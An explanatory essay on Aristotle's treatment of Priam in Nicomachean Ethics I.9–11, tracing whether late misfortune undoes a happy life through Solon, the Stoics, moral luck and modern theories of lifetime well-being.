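# Aristotle's Priam and whether late misfortune undoes a happy life

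## Solon's warning, Priam's fall and Aristotle's reply

Priam, the last king of Troy in Greek legend, prospered for most of a long life but lost nearly everything at the end: his sons, his city and finally his own life. Aristotle uses him in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a treatise of the fourth century BC on how human beings should live, to raise a problem about happiness. By happiness (*eudaimonia*) he means living and doing well, not a feeling of contentment. He holds that it depends mainly on how a person acts, which should make it largely independent of luck, yet hardly anyone would call Priam happy. Interpreters still disagree about what Aristotle concluded in these few pages (Book I, chapters 9 to 11), and modern philosophers have returned to the problem in work on luck, the value of whole lives and harm to the dead.

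Aristotle alludes to two stories without telling either.

### Solon and Croesus

The historian Herodotus describes Solon's visit to Croesus in *Herodotus, Selections, Part I*. Solon, an Athenian lawgiver, went abroad for ten years so that nobody could make him repeal his laws. He came to Sardis, the capital of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, when its king, Croesus, was at the height of his wealth. Croesus had servants show Solon the treasuries, then asked him who was the most *olbios* (prosperous, blessed) of all the men he had seen, expecting to hear his own name. Solon named Tellus, an Athenian of moderate means, whose city flourished, whose sons were good, whose grandchildren all survived, and who died routing an enemy near Eleusis. He ranked two brothers from Argos, Cleobis and Biton, second. When the oxen were late, they had pulled their mother's wagon forty-five stades, about eight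 kilometres, to the festival of Hera. Their mother prayed that the goddess give them the best thing a mortal can have, and the brothers lay down in the sanctuary, fell asleep and never woke.

Croesus was angry, and Solon explained that a life of seventy years has 26,250 days, no two of which bring the same thing, so human life is "entirely accident". A very rich man can bear a disaster better than others, but a man of modest means with good luck avoids it. Whoever keeps most of life's goods and ends well deserves to be called *olbios*. Until he dies, one should call him "not happy but fortunate", in the older translation *Herodotus, I 29-32*. Croesus took Solon for a fool and sent him away. Soon afterwards Croesus's son Atys was killed on a boar hunt by a spear thrown by the guest Croesus had sent to guard him.

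Hollmann (2015), in *Solon in Herodotus*, points out that Croesus uses *olbios* to mean great material wealth, while Solon uses it to mean a prosperity that only death can complete. The historical Solon may never have held this view. Chiasson (1986), in *The Herodotean Solon*, finds nothing in Solon's surviving poems to match the claim that only death makes prosperity secure, and he attributes the thought to Herodotus. He also notes an inconsistency, since the moral of the story about Cleobis and Biton is that a man is better off dead than alive, yet Solon gives first place to Tellus, who lived a longer and fuller life. "Look to the end" can therefore mean that death is itself a good or merely that it ends the risk of misfortune, and Aristotle separates these two ideas.

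### Priam's prosperity and ruin

In Homer's *Iliad*, Achilles recalls that Priam once surpassed everyone between Lesbos, Phrygia and the Hellespont in wealth and sons. Priam had fifty sons when the Greeks landed, nineteen of them by one mother, but by the last book he says that not one is left. Achilles has just killed his son Hector, who had guarded the city, and the old king has come to the Greek camp to kiss Achilles' hands and ransom the body. In A. T. Murray's 1924 translation, Priam calls himself "utterly unblest".

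According to Apollodorus's *Epitome*, a summary of Greek myth that James Frazer edited in 1921, Achilles's son Neoptolemus then killed Priam at the altar of Zeus, where Priam had taken refuge. The Greeks burned the city, threw Priam's grandson Astyanax from the battlements, slaughtered his daughter Polyxena on Achilles's grave and shared out the women of his family as prizes. Ancient versions differ in details that don't affect Aristotle's argument. In one of them, Neoptolemus drags Priam from the altar and kills him at his own door.

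### What Aristotle means by happiness

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle observes that nearly everyone calls happiness the highest good achievable by action and equates being happy with living well and doing well, but that people disagree about what happiness consists in. His own answer starts from the idea of a function, or characteristic work. A good lyre-player plays the lyre well, and if human beings as such have a characteristic work, the human good will lie in doing that work well. Humans share growth with plants and perception with animals, so what remains as their own is a life of reason in action. Doing any work well means doing it with the excellence that belongs to it, so Aristotle concludes that the human good is "activity of soul in accordance with virtue" and, if there are several virtues, in accordance with the best and most complete. He adds that this activity must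 be "in a complete life", because one day does not make a man happy, just as one swallow does not make a summer. Interpreters disagree about whether a complete life has to be a whole lifetime.

*Virtue* (*aretē*) here means excellence, a settled state of character or mind such as justice, generosity or practical wisdom. *Activity* means exercising such a state rather than merely possessing it. A sleeping man may keep his virtue and accomplish nothing, and the Olympic crown goes to someone who competes, even if the strongest man is in the stands. This distinction matters a good deal for Priam. Several chapters before mentioning him, Aristotle remarks that a man could possess virtue while suffering the greatest misfortunes, and that nobody would call such a man happy "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs". He therefore rejects from the start the view that virtue alone is enough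 for happiness.

Happiness also needs *external goods*, meaning goods outside a person's soul that depend partly on luck, such as friends, children, wealth and honour. In chapter 8, Aristotle says that noble action is impossible, or at least not easy, without them. He adds that lacking some of these goods takes the lustre off happiness, and that a man who had good children and lost them to death is perhaps even less likely to be happy than a childless one. That description would fit Priam, whom Aristotle has not yet named. But Aristotle also resists equating happiness with good fortune. He says that leaving the greatest and noblest of things to chance would be a very defective arrangement.

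### The argument of chapters 9 and 10

Aristotle mentions Priam at the end of chapter 9. He has just said that a child cannot be happy, because happiness requires complete virtue and a complete life, and a child is too young for virtuous action. He says a complete life is necessary because fortunes change. Even the most prosperous man may meet great misfortunes in old age, as Priam is said to have done, and nobody calls a man happy who has suffered such misfortunes and died wretchedly.

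In the next chapter, Aristotle asks whether we can call anyone happy while he is still alive, and what Solon's advice means. It could mean that a man is happy once he is dead. Aristotle finds this absurd, at least for anyone who thinks that happiness is an activity, because the dead do nothing. Solon may instead have meant that we can safely call a man blessed only once he is dead, since he is then beyond the reach of misfortune. (*Blessed* translates *makarios*, a word of higher praise than "happy", though interpreters dispute whether Aristotle means anything more by it.) This reading is more sensible but still has a difficulty, because most people believe that dishonour, or the fortunes of one's descendants, can be good or bad for the dead. Aristotle postpones that difficulty to chapter 11.

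Aristotle's main objection is logical. If we can correctly say after a man's death that he was happy, then there was a time when he was happy, and it was true to say so then. Anyone who refused to say it because the man's luck might still change was refusing to state a truth. The objection works against people who think that a man is happy at particular times. It has less force against someone who thinks that only whole lives are happy or unhappy. T. H. Irwin (1999), in *Permanent Happiness*, interprets Solon as holding this second view, that happiness is success over a lifetime and an observer can establish it only when the lifetime is over. Aristotle therefore needs to do more than show that Solon's position is odd.

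Aristotle asks why people are so cautious about calling anyone happy. They assume that happiness lasts, and they see that fortune does not. If happiness kept pace with fortune, we would have to call the same man happy, then wretched, then happy again, which would make him a "chameleon". Aristotle replies that following fortune is a mistake. Human life needs good fortune as an addition, but virtuous activities control happiness, and the opposite activities control its opposite. He does not mean that virtuous activity is sufficient for happiness. On Irwin's account, he means that it makes the decisive contribution once a person has a reasonable supply of external goods.

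Aristotle goes on to say that virtuous activity is the most lasting thing human beings do. It is more durable even than scientific knowledge, because happy people engage in it so continuously that they have no chance to forget it. Presumably he means that a geometer who stops practising forgets his theorems, while daily life keeps giving a just man occasions to act justly. On this view, happiness has the permanence people expect of it because happy people constantly exercise their virtue, not because they are protected from bad luck.

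Aristotle still grants that luck matters. Small pieces of good or bad luck make no real difference to a life, but many great successes make it more blessed, both because they adorn it and because a good man uses them well. Many great misfortunes "crush and maim" happiness, since they bring pain and hinder many activities. Even then, a man's nobility shows if he bears them calmly out of greatness of soul and not because he feels nothing.

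### The verdict

Aristotle gives his verdict at 1101a6–21 (page and line numbers in a standard Greek edition), after a comparison with the crafts. He says the truly good and wise man bears every kind of luck becomingly and always does the finest thing that circumstances allow, just as a good general makes the best use of the army he has and a good shoemaker makes the best shoe out of the hides he gets. Aristotle holds that activities give a life its character, and he ties misery to hateful and base action. Since such a man will never do anything hateful or base, he cannot become *miserable* (*athlios*), the opposite of happy.

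The result has several parts:

- The happy man never becomes miserable, but he will not be blessed if he meets with luck like Priam's.
- Ordinary misfortunes do not dislodge him from his happiness. Many great ones do.
- After these he does not become happy again in a short time. If he recovers at all, it is over a long and complete time in which he achieves many great and fine things.

A good man whom such misfortunes have dislodged is therefore in a condition between happiness and misery. The shoemaker illustrates this rather well, since the best shoe that anyone could make from bad leather may still be a bad shoe. But the comparison does not establish that the craftsman keeps his skill. Aristotle says that "we think" the good man bears all chances well. His only support for this is that virtuous activity is durable, yet great misfortunes hinder that activity.

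Aristotle closes by restating the definition of happiness to include luck. The happy man is active in accordance with complete virtue and has enough external goods, not for some chance period but throughout a complete life. Aristotle asks whether we must add that he will go on living this way and die accordingly, noting that the future is hidden from us and that happiness is in every way complete. If we do add it, we shall call blessed those living people who have these things and will continue to have them, though blessed only as human beings are. This partly concedes Solon's point. We may call a living man happy, but on the stricter definition, whether we are right depends partly on his future.

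### The prosperous Priam and the virtuous Priam

Aristotle never says that Priam was a good man ruined by luck, though later discussions usually take him to be one. In chapter 9 Aristotle calls him most prosperous, which is all the example needs to show how much can change in the course of a life. In chapter 10 he refers to "Priamic" luck without describing Priam, and asks what such luck would do to a man who is already happy, and therefore already virtuous. The idea that Priam himself was virtuous comes from combining the two passages.

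Oele (2010), in *Suffering, Pity and Friendship*, says openly that Aristotle "must have considered" Priam virtuous, or he would not have brought him into a discussion of virtue and flourishing. She also sees Priam's journey to Achilles as acting as nobly as circumstances permit. That is a fair reading of Homer, but it is not evidence of what Aristotle thought of Priam. Martha Nussbaum (1986), in *The Fragility of Goodness*, writes more cautiously that Priam had "presumably" kept a stably virtuous character throughout his life. The assumption is harmless as long as one remembers where it comes from. The problem depends on it, because if Priam had been merely rich and powerful, his fall would show only that riches and power are insecure, which nobody denies.

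The remark that nobody calls such a man happy needs similar caution, because Aristotle is reporting what people say. Nussbaum considers whether this might be an unreflective belief that he goes on to criticise, and decides from the rest of the text that he accepts it. She seems to be right on the main point, since chapter 10 confirms that great misfortunes can end happiness. But Aristotle does not accept all of common opinion. The Greek adverb for Priam's "wretched" end is *athliōs*, from the same word Aristotle uses for the misery that a happy man can never fall into. Either he is speaking loosely in chapter 9, as ordinary people do, or the adverb describes only the manner of Priam's end and not the condition of a good man.

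Three questions remain. Great misfortunes can end a good man's happiness, but they might do so by removing the means of acting well or by removing something worth having in itself. Priam's misfortunes also came in old age, after decades of prosperity, and their lateness may make his life worse or may only have left him no time to recover. And since Aristotle put off the difficulty about the dead, Priam's happiness may depend only on what happened before he died, or also on what the Greeks then did to his family and his city.

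## How misfortune damages happiness: external goods and luck

In chapter 8 Aristotle says that some external goods, such as friends, riches and political power, are used "as instruments" of fine action, while others, such as good birth and good children, give happiness its lustre. Chapter 10 similarly describes two effects of great misfortune, which hinders activity and causes pain. A loss may therefore deprive a good man of the means to act well, or it may spoil his life regardless of what he can still do. Interpreters disagree about whether Aristotle recognised the second possibility.

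### Blocked and impeded activity

Nussbaum distinguishes several ways in which bad luck gets in the way of acting well. It can take away a resource, which blocks the activity if nobody could act without that resource. Otherwise the loss only impedes the activity, as when a man who has become poor can still give, but not much. Bad luck can also take away the person the activity involves. A friend's death ends the friendship as something two people do together, and money or power cannot replace it, whereas a friend's temporary absence only impedes the friendship. Nussbaum grants that Aristotle never sets out these distinctions and that his examples include all these kinds of loss.

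Most of Priam's losses took away means or opportunities for virtuous activity. The war drained his treasury long before the end, which left him less to be generous with. The sack of Troy took his kingdom, so he could no longer rule at all, justly or otherwise. His sons died over the course of the war, which gradually reduced what he could do as a father. Hector's death deprived him of both a son and the city's chief defender. Priam's own death ended all his activity, but Tellus's death did the same, and Solon still ranked Tellus as the happiest of men. If misfortune made Priam unhappy, it did so while he was still alive to act.

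### Whether some losses are bad in themselves

The loss of Hector seems bad for Priam apart from any activity it blocked, and Irwin argues that Aristotle would agree. On Aristotle's account, happiness is complete, meaning that no added good could make it better. Aristotle also thinks that the goods of fortune are real goods. If happiness left them out, adding them would make something better than happiness, which is impossible. So happiness must include them. Irwin also points out that when Aristotle mentions childlessness and bereavement, he does not say that they are bad because they hurt or because they prevent virtuous action. Similarly, a great-souled man values honour as the fitting prize for virtue, not as something he needs in order to act well. But Irwin excludes a vicious man's health or wealth from happiness, because such a man will misuse it.

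Brown, in *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity*, reads the same chapter differently because of its grammar. Aristotle writes that happiness needs external goods, *for* it is impossible or difficult to do fine actions without equipment. He then gives two reasons: we use some goods as tools, and the lack of others mars blessedness. Many interpreters take the remark about blessedness as a separate reason why happiness needs external goods. Brown argues that in the Greek it explains why fine *action* needs them. On his reading, even bereavement matters only because it hinders virtuous activity. His explanation is psychological: a good man cannot choose that his children live, but he rightly wishes for it, since virtue includes caring about what is valuable, and when such wishes go unfulfilled, he is less able to choose well.

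Hirji (2020), in *External Goods and the Complete Exercise of Virtue in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, reads the grammar much as Brown does but doubts his explanation. She argues that good people wish for things because those things are good, so the value of what they lose comes before their grief. She raises a related objection to John Cooper's view that Hector's death mars Priam's happiness by preventing what father and son would later have done together. The death, she says, is surely bad for Priam partly because Hector was valuable in himself.

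Irwin and Brown both accept that luck like Priam's can end happiness, and they differ only about how. If Hector had died abroad and Priam had never heard of it, Irwin could say that Priam's life had already become worse. On Brown's account it is hard to see what would have changed, since Priam would go on choosing as well as before. Brown's reading seems to fit the Greek better, though Irwin's seems to handle the example better.

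### Happy or only blessed?

Some readers may have tried to avoid that conclusion. When Aristotle says that the happy man will not be blessed if he meets with Priam's luck, he could mean that the man stays happy and loses only blessedness. Nussbaum attributes this reading to W. D. Ross and H. H. Joachim, two twentieth-century Oxford scholars. As she describes their view, happiness is virtuous activity, which luck cannot diminish, and blessedness is happiness with good fortune added. She suspects the influence of Immanuel Kant, who held that luck can affect a person's happiness but not his moral worth. White (1988), in *Rational Self-Sufficiency and Greek Ethics*, a severe review of her book, answers that Joachim held only a very diluted form of the view and that Ross did not hold it at all. Ross's translation gives this some support, since it says that misfortunes "crush and maim happiness"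 where the Greek has them crushing *to makarion*, blessedness.

Aristotle does change words in the middle of the sentence, which favours this reading, but the surrounding Greek, much of which Jimenez gives beside her translation in *Aristotle on Enduring Evils While Staying Happy*, counts against it. A few lines earlier Aristotle says that no *makarios* can become miserable, and he then draws the same conclusion about the *eudaimōn*, apparently without thinking that he has changed the subject. In the next sentence he says that many great misfortunes will move such a man from his *eudaimonia*, and that he will not become *eudaimōn* again in a short time, which implies that he has lost it. Nussbaum adds a passage from Book IX in which Aristotle asks whether the *eudaimōn* needs friends, reports an argument that *makarioi* do not, and concludes that the *eudaimōn* does.

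Nussbaum also relies on the closing formula of chapter 10, which mentions external goods and which she regards as being as formal a definition as any in the work. Brown objects that Aristotle is asking there whether we may call a living man happy, so we need to know whether the man has the resources to go on acting well, not merely whether he acts well now. This is a fair objection to making external goods part of the definition, but it still leaves them as a condition of happiness, which is all Nussbaum needs here.

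### The Stoics and Antiochus

If Aristotle believed that a good man can lose his happiness through misfortune, he may have been wrong. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens a generation after his death, defended the *sufficiency thesis*, the claim that virtue alone is enough for happiness. As Jimenez points out, Aristotle follows Socrates in holding that wealth, power and even health are reliably good only for a good person, since others misuse them. The Stoics could start from this view, and they inferred that only virtue is good. They called the rest "preferred indifferents", things that are reasonable to choose but make no difference to how well one lives.

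A Stoic can agree that Priam had every reason to protect his son Hector and still say that Priam's own success lay in trying well. The Stoic speaker in the third book of Cicero's *De Finibus* compares this to an archer who does everything he can to aim straight. A gust of wind may make him miss, but he has still shot well. Aristotle's example of the shoemaker seems to support the Stoics too, since a shoemaker can use all his skill on bad leather. Philosophy for Life's *Martha Nussbaum on human fragility* gives the modern example of James Stockdale, an American officer who drew on Stoic philosophy to cope with seven years of imprisonment and torture in Vietnam.

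But a follower of Aristotle can admire Stockdale's endurance without calling him happy. Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle whom Hirji quotes, replied to the Stoics by comparing virtue to a flute-player's skill. The player may exercise his skill in bad conditions, but its end is playing when he is healthy, has the flute he wants and is untroubled.

Antiochus of Ascalon, who taught Cicero in Athens in the first century BC, took a middle position, holding that virtue is enough for a happy life but that the *happiest* life also needs bodily and external goods. Cicero has his friend Piso present this view in the fifth book of *De Finibus*, then tests it on two Romans. Metellus held the highest offices and left behind sons who had become consuls. Regulus died a prisoner, after his captors had starved him and kept him from sleeping. If both men were wise, the Stoics must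 say that Metellus was no happier than Regulus, while Antiochus can say that both were happy but Metellus was happier.

Antiochus's view is attractive, but Cicero objects that if captivity and starvation are real evils, it is unclear why enough of them would not make a wise man unhappy. Antiochus answers that such things count for almost nothing beside virtue, like stars beside the sun. Aristotle gives them more weight. Antiochus would have to call a virtuous Priam happy but not as happy as possible, whereas Aristotle puts him below happiness and above misery.

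Aristotle argues in Book VII, chapter 13 that no activity is complete if something impedes it, and that happiness is complete, so the happy man needs goods of the body and of fortune to keep his activity unimpeded. In the translation that Jimenez uses, he says that people who call a good man happy on the rack ("the wheel" in other translations) or in great misfortune are "talking nonsense". Calling the view nonsense doesn't refute it, but the premise about impediments shows where Aristotle and the Stoics disagree. The Stoics can reply that acting well consists in choosing well, which torture need not impede. For Aristotle, many kinds of acting well also involve carrying something out in the world, and a king who has lost his city can no longer carry out the actions of a king.

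### Room for noble action

Not every misfortune does this much damage. Jimenez asks whether a misfortune leaves room for noble action, and whether the nobility of that action makes up for the pain and loss. In her examples from Aristotle's discussion of courage, a soldier who dies for his city loses a great deal but chooses something noble, while a brave man in a storm at sea or with a fatal disease has nothing noble to choose and only suffers what happens. She compares Priam to the man in the storm. He was already old when disaster came, and apart from enduring it he was "on the receiving end".

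Priam's ransom of Hector's body makes this look too simple. He sets out though his wife begs him not to, crosses the plain at night and comes back with the body and an eleven-day truce for the funeral. This is plainly a noble act by an old man with few means left. But it fails the other half of the test, because a funeral hardly makes up for Hector's death.

Hirji offers an explanation of why such an action can be admirable without making Priam happy. In the *Politics* (VII.13), Aristotle contrasts actions that produce good things with actions that are noble only because circumstances make them necessary, such as just punishment, which removes something bad. He says that a good man would make noble use of poverty and disease, but that blessedness lies in their opposites. Hirji concludes that happiness consists in the complete exercise of virtue, which aims at ends that are good without qualification.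 Ransoming a corpse is clearly one of the necessary actions, since nobody would want the occasion for it. Other cases are harder to classify because one can describe most good things as the removal of something bad, a worry Hirji raises herself.

Priam's end leaves him even less room to act. In Apollodorus's version, Neoptolemus kills him at the altar and he can do nothing. Virgil, writing three centuries after Aristotle, has the old king put on his armour and throw a spear that does no harm. Hirji says that a soldier who faces certain defeat and dies fighting to avoid slavery acts courageously, but that his action falls short of the complete exercise of courage. The same seems true of Virgil's Priam.

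### Luck in a life and luck in a person's worth

Whether luck affected how well Priam's life went is a separate question from whether it affected how good a man he was. The second question concerns *moral luck*, the dependence of a person's moral standing on things outside that person's control. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams introduced the term in a pair of essays in the 1970s. Williams expected it to sound like a contradiction, because many people suppose that morality, at least, is safe from luck. Linn (2025) gives a standard example in *Aristotle and Contemporary Theories of Luck*. Two people drive home drunk. One meets nobody, and the other hits and kills a pedestrian. Both made the same choice and neither controlled who was in the road, yet we blame the second driver more.

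In chapter 12, Aristotle says that we praise justice and virtue, whereas we prize happiness and call it blessed. If so, a good man can lose his happiness without deserving any less praise, and we can pity Priam without thinking worse of him. Nussbaum conflates happiness with praiseworthiness when she writes that, for Aristotle, chance can diminish the "ethical praiseworthiness of life, not just happy feeling", though she is right that Priam loses more than a feeling.

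Athanassoulis, in *Aristotle on Constitutive, Developmental, and Resultant Moral Luck*, sorts Aristotle's remarks by the kind of luck involved. Luck in how actions turn out matters least to moral worth, because Aristotle judges people mainly by their characters. On this view, the two drunk drivers are equally to blame. Williams's best-known example is the painter Gauguin, who left his family for his art and whose choice may seem justified only if he painted well. Athanassoulis follows Anthony Kenny in judging Gauguin by what he was willing to do to his family and how well he knew his own talent when he left.

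Luck in upbringing has a deeper effect because it shapes character. People become virtuous by practice, which depends on parents, role models and laws they did not choose. A good character, once formed, gives them some protection against later bad luck. The luck that mattered most to Priam's moral worth would then be the luck of his youth, long before the Trojan War.

Athanassoulis also adopts Nussbaum's suggestion that human goodness is valuable partly because it is vulnerable. White objects that Nussbaum gives no evidence that Aristotle believed this, rather than the simpler view that some valuable things are vulnerable. The chapters on Priam require only the simpler view.

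Priam's fall may not have been a matter of luck in Aristotle's strict sense. In the *Physics* he defines luck (*tuchē*) as a result that someone could have aimed at but that comes about incidentally while he is aiming at something else. For instance, a man goes to the market on other business and happens to meet somebody who owes him money. The Greeks, however, meant to destroy Troy. Linn argues that Aristotle also has a broader notion of good fortune (*eutuchia*), which covers whatever lies outside a person's control and contributes to happiness, including stable things such as an inborn temperament. She concludes that not all moral luck is luck in the strict sense.

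A matching notion of bad fortune suits Priam better, though not perfectly. Priam had a part in the disaster, which Aristotle does not mention. In the *Iliad*, when the Trojan elder Antenor proposes giving Helen back to the Greeks, Priam lets his son Paris refuse.

### Whether ruin can corrupt a good character

Aristotle argues that a good man cannot become miserable because he will never do anything hateful. Euripides' tragedy *Hecuba*, about Priam's widow, gives reason to doubt that a good person never will. When the Greeks, who have enslaved Hecuba, sacrifice her daughter Polyxena, she grieves but keeps her dignity, and remarks that a noble person stays noble in misfortune. Then she learns that Polymestor, a family friend to whom Priam had sent their youngest son for safety, has murdered the boy for his gold. She lures Polymestor into a tent, where she and her women kill his two young sons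 and put out his eyes. He foretells that she will turn into a dog.

In Nussbaum's reading of the play, Hecuba's goodness depended on trusting other people, and her character collapsed when a friend's betrayal destroyed that trust. In an interview with Bill Moyers, quoted in Brain Pickings' *Philosopher Martha Nussbaum on How to Live with Our Human Fragility* (2014), Nussbaum argues more generally that being good requires openness to things beyond one's control, so it must always be possible to be "morally destroyed by something you couldn't prevent".

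If she is right, Aristotle has a serious problem, because his ruined man escapes misery only by keeping his character. Replying that Hecuba was never fully virtuous does not help if the only evidence is that she broke, because then no case could count against Aristotle. Even if Polymestor deserved punishment, as Agamemnon decides in the play, that does not excuse killing his children. As Jimenez notes, Aristotle allows that a good man may endure something shameful for a great and noble end. His example of acting under pressure is a man whose family a tyrant threatens to kill, but Hecuba's revenge saves nobody.

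Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives further reason for doubt. He describes old people as ungenerous and fearful, and as suspicious because experience has taught them distrust. He is generalising about the old, not the virtuous, but the passage shows that he knew what a long life of disappointments can do to people. His claim about the good man is better taken as a reasonable expectation than a guarantee. Homer's Priam meets that expectation. In the last book of the *Iliad*, Hecuba says she would like to eat Achilles' liver, but Priam, who has lost the same son, goes to the camp and kisses Achilles' hands.

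## Whether a bad ending changes the value of the earlier years

Priam could have lost his happiness when Troy fell only if he had been happy before, and on some readings of Aristotle he never was. Aristotle holds that happiness requires a complete life. If that means a whole lifetime, a man whose old age is ruined was not happy even in his best years.

### Whether Priam was ever happy

The best evidence for the lifetime reading comes from the *Eudemian Ethics*, which most scholars think Aristotle wrote before the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He defines happiness there as the activity of a complete life in accordance with complete virtue (Book II, chapter 1). He supports this with the common opinion that nobody can be happy for a single day, or as a child, or at every stage of life. He says this is why Solon was right that we should call nobody happy while he is alive, but only when he has reached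 his end (*telos*), "since nothing incomplete is happy". According to *Complete Life in the Eudemian Ethics* (Vinje, 2022), most scholars infer that happiness belongs to a finished lifetime, and a few also require the person to have passed through youth, maturity and old age.

Irwin also reads the *Eudemian Ethics* in this way, and he notes that this reading implies Priam was never happy. But he argues that Aristotle takes a different view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where luck like Priam's can end a man's happiness. If happiness requires a complete life, such a man must have had one before his misfortunes, so a complete life cannot be a lifetime. Aristotle also allows such a man to recover over "some long and complete time", which would be impossible by definition if a complete time were a lifetime.

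Irwin also explains how a life can be complete while it is still going on. Happiness is supposed to lack nothing, yet a living man can always add another good action. Irwin answers that happiness needs enough instances of each kind of good, not every possible instance. A rich man who inherits a legacy can spend more on his city than before, which makes him happier but adds no new kind of good to his life. By the same reasoning, a king who had ruled well for decades would not need another decade to be happy.

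At the end of chapter 10, Aristotle asks whether the happy man must also die as he has lived. This counts against Irwin, because if he must, Priam was not happy even at his height. But Aristotle only asks this, whereas he says outright that a man can lose his happiness. His earlier remark that nobody calls Priam happy does not show that Priam was never happy, since people may mean only that he was not happy at the end.

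Vinje thinks that even the *Eudemian Ethics* does not support the lifetime reading. Aristotle says there that the activity of anything incomplete is incomplete. If a life becomes complete only when it is over, its activity is incomplete while anyone is living it, and nobody can be happy until he is dead. Yet in the *Metaphysics* Aristotle puts living well and being happy in the same class as seeing, which is complete at every moment. Someone who is seeing something has already seen it, whereas someone who is building a house has not yet built it. (Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, argued that the *Metaphysics* passage came from another work and that interpreters should not apply it elsewhere.) Vinje concludes that a life takes a long time to become complete, but that happiness need not then last until death.

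Vinje explains Aristotle's praise of Solon through the word *telos*, which Aristotle has just defined as the best thing, for whose sake we choose everything else. Death does not fit that definition, so he could agree with Solon that a person must reach an end, but mean the best thing rather than death. This is ingenious, but it fits the sentence badly, because Aristotle contrasts reaching one's end with being alive, and a man who reached it in his prime would be doing both. The claim that nobody can be happy for one day is also a problem for Vinje, because if happiness is complete at every moment, a day of it should be enough. She replies that Aristotle held this opinion less firmly, and that in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says only that one day does not *make* a man happy. The lifetime reading still seems more natural for the *Eudemian Ethics*, despite the conflict she identifies. For the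 *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Priam appears, Irwin's argument is stronger.

A violent death does not necessarily spoil a happy life. Vinje, in *Aristotle on the Fine Death* (2026), argues that a soldier's courageous death in battle is compatible with happiness. She understands his choice through Aristotle's idea of mixed actions, which nobody would choose for their own sake but a sensible person would choose in the circumstances, such as throwing cargo overboard in a storm. Tellus died courageously in battle. Priam's ending was bad mainly because of what he lost before he died.

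Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens about fifteen years after Aristotle's death, objected to Solon's advice. Number 75 of the *Vatican Sayings*, a collection of Epicurean maxims, is that "look to the end of a long life" shows ingratitude for past goods. Another maxim is that we should heal misfortune with gratitude for what we have had and the knowledge that nobody can undo the past. Priam would have found this hard to follow, since remembering Hector was a large part of his grief. But whatever he felt, if he lived well with his sons for decades, the fall of Troy did not change that fact. Those years might still count for less in the value of his life as a whole.

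### Adding up a life

Modern philosophers usually distinguish *momentary well-being*, which is how well a person is faring at a given time, from *lifetime well-being*, which is how well a person's life as a whole goes for that person. On the *additive view*, lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being, and the order of good and bad times makes no difference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Priam lived for eight decades, seven rated +8 for well-being and the last rated −10. We can compare him with a man who has the same decades but the terrible one first, and with a man whose life is fairly good throughout.

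| Life | Sum | Sum if the last decade counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Priam: seven decades at +8, then one at −10 | 46 | 36 |
| Reversed: one decade at −10, then seven at +8 | 46 | 54 |
| Steady: eight decades at +5 | 40 | 45 |

On the additive view, Priam's life and the reversed life are equally good, and both are better than the steady life. Many people would choose the reversed life over Priam's, and some would also choose the steady life over his. Giving more weight to later years produces that ranking. If the last decade counts more than 1.4 times as much as any other, Priam's life ranks below the steady one.

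A defender of the additive view can reply that people do not hold the numbers fixed. A ruined king who remembers his throne suffers more than a child who has known nothing else, and people can easily count that suffering twice, although the −10 already includes it. Fred Feldman, whom Kauppinen discusses in *The Narrative Calculus* (2014), suggests that we tacitly add to the rising life the pleasure of watching things improve. Or, he says, we may be admiring a kind of beauty in its shape, which does not benefit the person living it.

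### Decline and undoing

David Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, makes the best-known case against the additive view. He imagines one life that begins in deprivation and rises through struggle to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that slides from a blissful childhood and early triumphs into disaster and a miserable old age. Even if both lives contain the same total well-being, he thinks most people would say the rising life is better. He also points out that, oddly, the additive view implies that a happy childhood permanently raises the lowest value a life could fall to. Yet nobody reading the opening chapters of a biography thinks a happy childhood has already limited how badly the life can turn out.

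Velleman disagrees with Michael Slote, another American philosopher, who explained similar examples by saying that later years simply matter more. Suppose a politician can have ten years of success either in his thirties or in his fifties and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that he would not care which, unless he learned that the early success came just before a collapse or that the late success rewarded decades of work.

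Velleman compares two lives in which the good and bad years come at the same times. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows at once. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness with the same partner. The person is equally well off at every moment in both lives, but Velleman thinks the second life is better because the ten years are the foundation of the later happiness rather than a "dead loss". On this *narrative view*, relations between earlier and later events also affect lifetime well-being.

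Velleman thinks some turns of events may damage a life so badly that no amount of earlier happiness makes up for them, and he finds some wisdom in Solon's refusal to call Croesus happy. No system of weights can represent this view. If the last decade counts double, for example, raising Priam's seven good decades from +8 to +10 puts his life back above the steady one, by 50 to 45.

Priam's life slopes downward, but its ending also destroyed much of his work as king, because the Greeks sacked the city he had governed and killed the sons who were to inherit it. Suppose instead that Troy had survived and Priam had spent his last decade in agony from an illness, also at −10, while Hector ruled well in his place. The slope would be the same, but his achievements would have survived. If the fall of Troy seems worse for his life than an equally miserable illness, the slope cannot be the whole explanation.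 But the sack did not undo the good that Priam's just judgments did when he was a young king, or the good his generosity did for people who later died.

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, supports this distinction. He considers whether rising lives seem better because improvement has good effects, because people want it, because late goods are worth more, or because improvement is good in itself. He finds none of these explanations sufficient and argues that a rise is usually a sign of something else, such as the success of a long project. He imagines two people attached for life to machines that stimulate pleasure, which slowly increases for one and slowly decreases for the other. If the totals are equal, the order hardly seems to matter. He also compares John Riggins, an American football player whose life we may suppose peaked at thirty-three, with Jack McKeon, a baseball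 manager who had his greatest success in his seventies. Riggins's early peak is no reason to think his life was worse, because that is when football players succeed. A king who hopes to leave his city to his sons has a different kind of project, whose success depends a good deal on how things stand at the end.

Kauppinen goes further with a rough formula for the narrative value of an event. It multiplies the event's contribution to the person's goals by the value of those goals and by how far the person deserves success through his own efforts. The narrative value of a life is the sum of these values. Once Troy has fallen, much of what Priam did to secure its future contributes far less than it would have if the city had survived. Because the terms multiply, an event that wrecks a goal is worse for someone who deserved to reach it, which may be why the fall of a good king seems worse than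 that of an idle one.

Elizabeth Harman suggested a case to Kauppinen that his formula does not easily explain. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance of gay people, another lives through the opposite change, and neither does anything to bring it about. The first man's life still seems better. Kauppinen tentatively answers that when people identify with a group, its successes and failures become part of their own stories. This answer fits Priam's case fairly well, since he was king of Troy and the city's fall would be part of his story.

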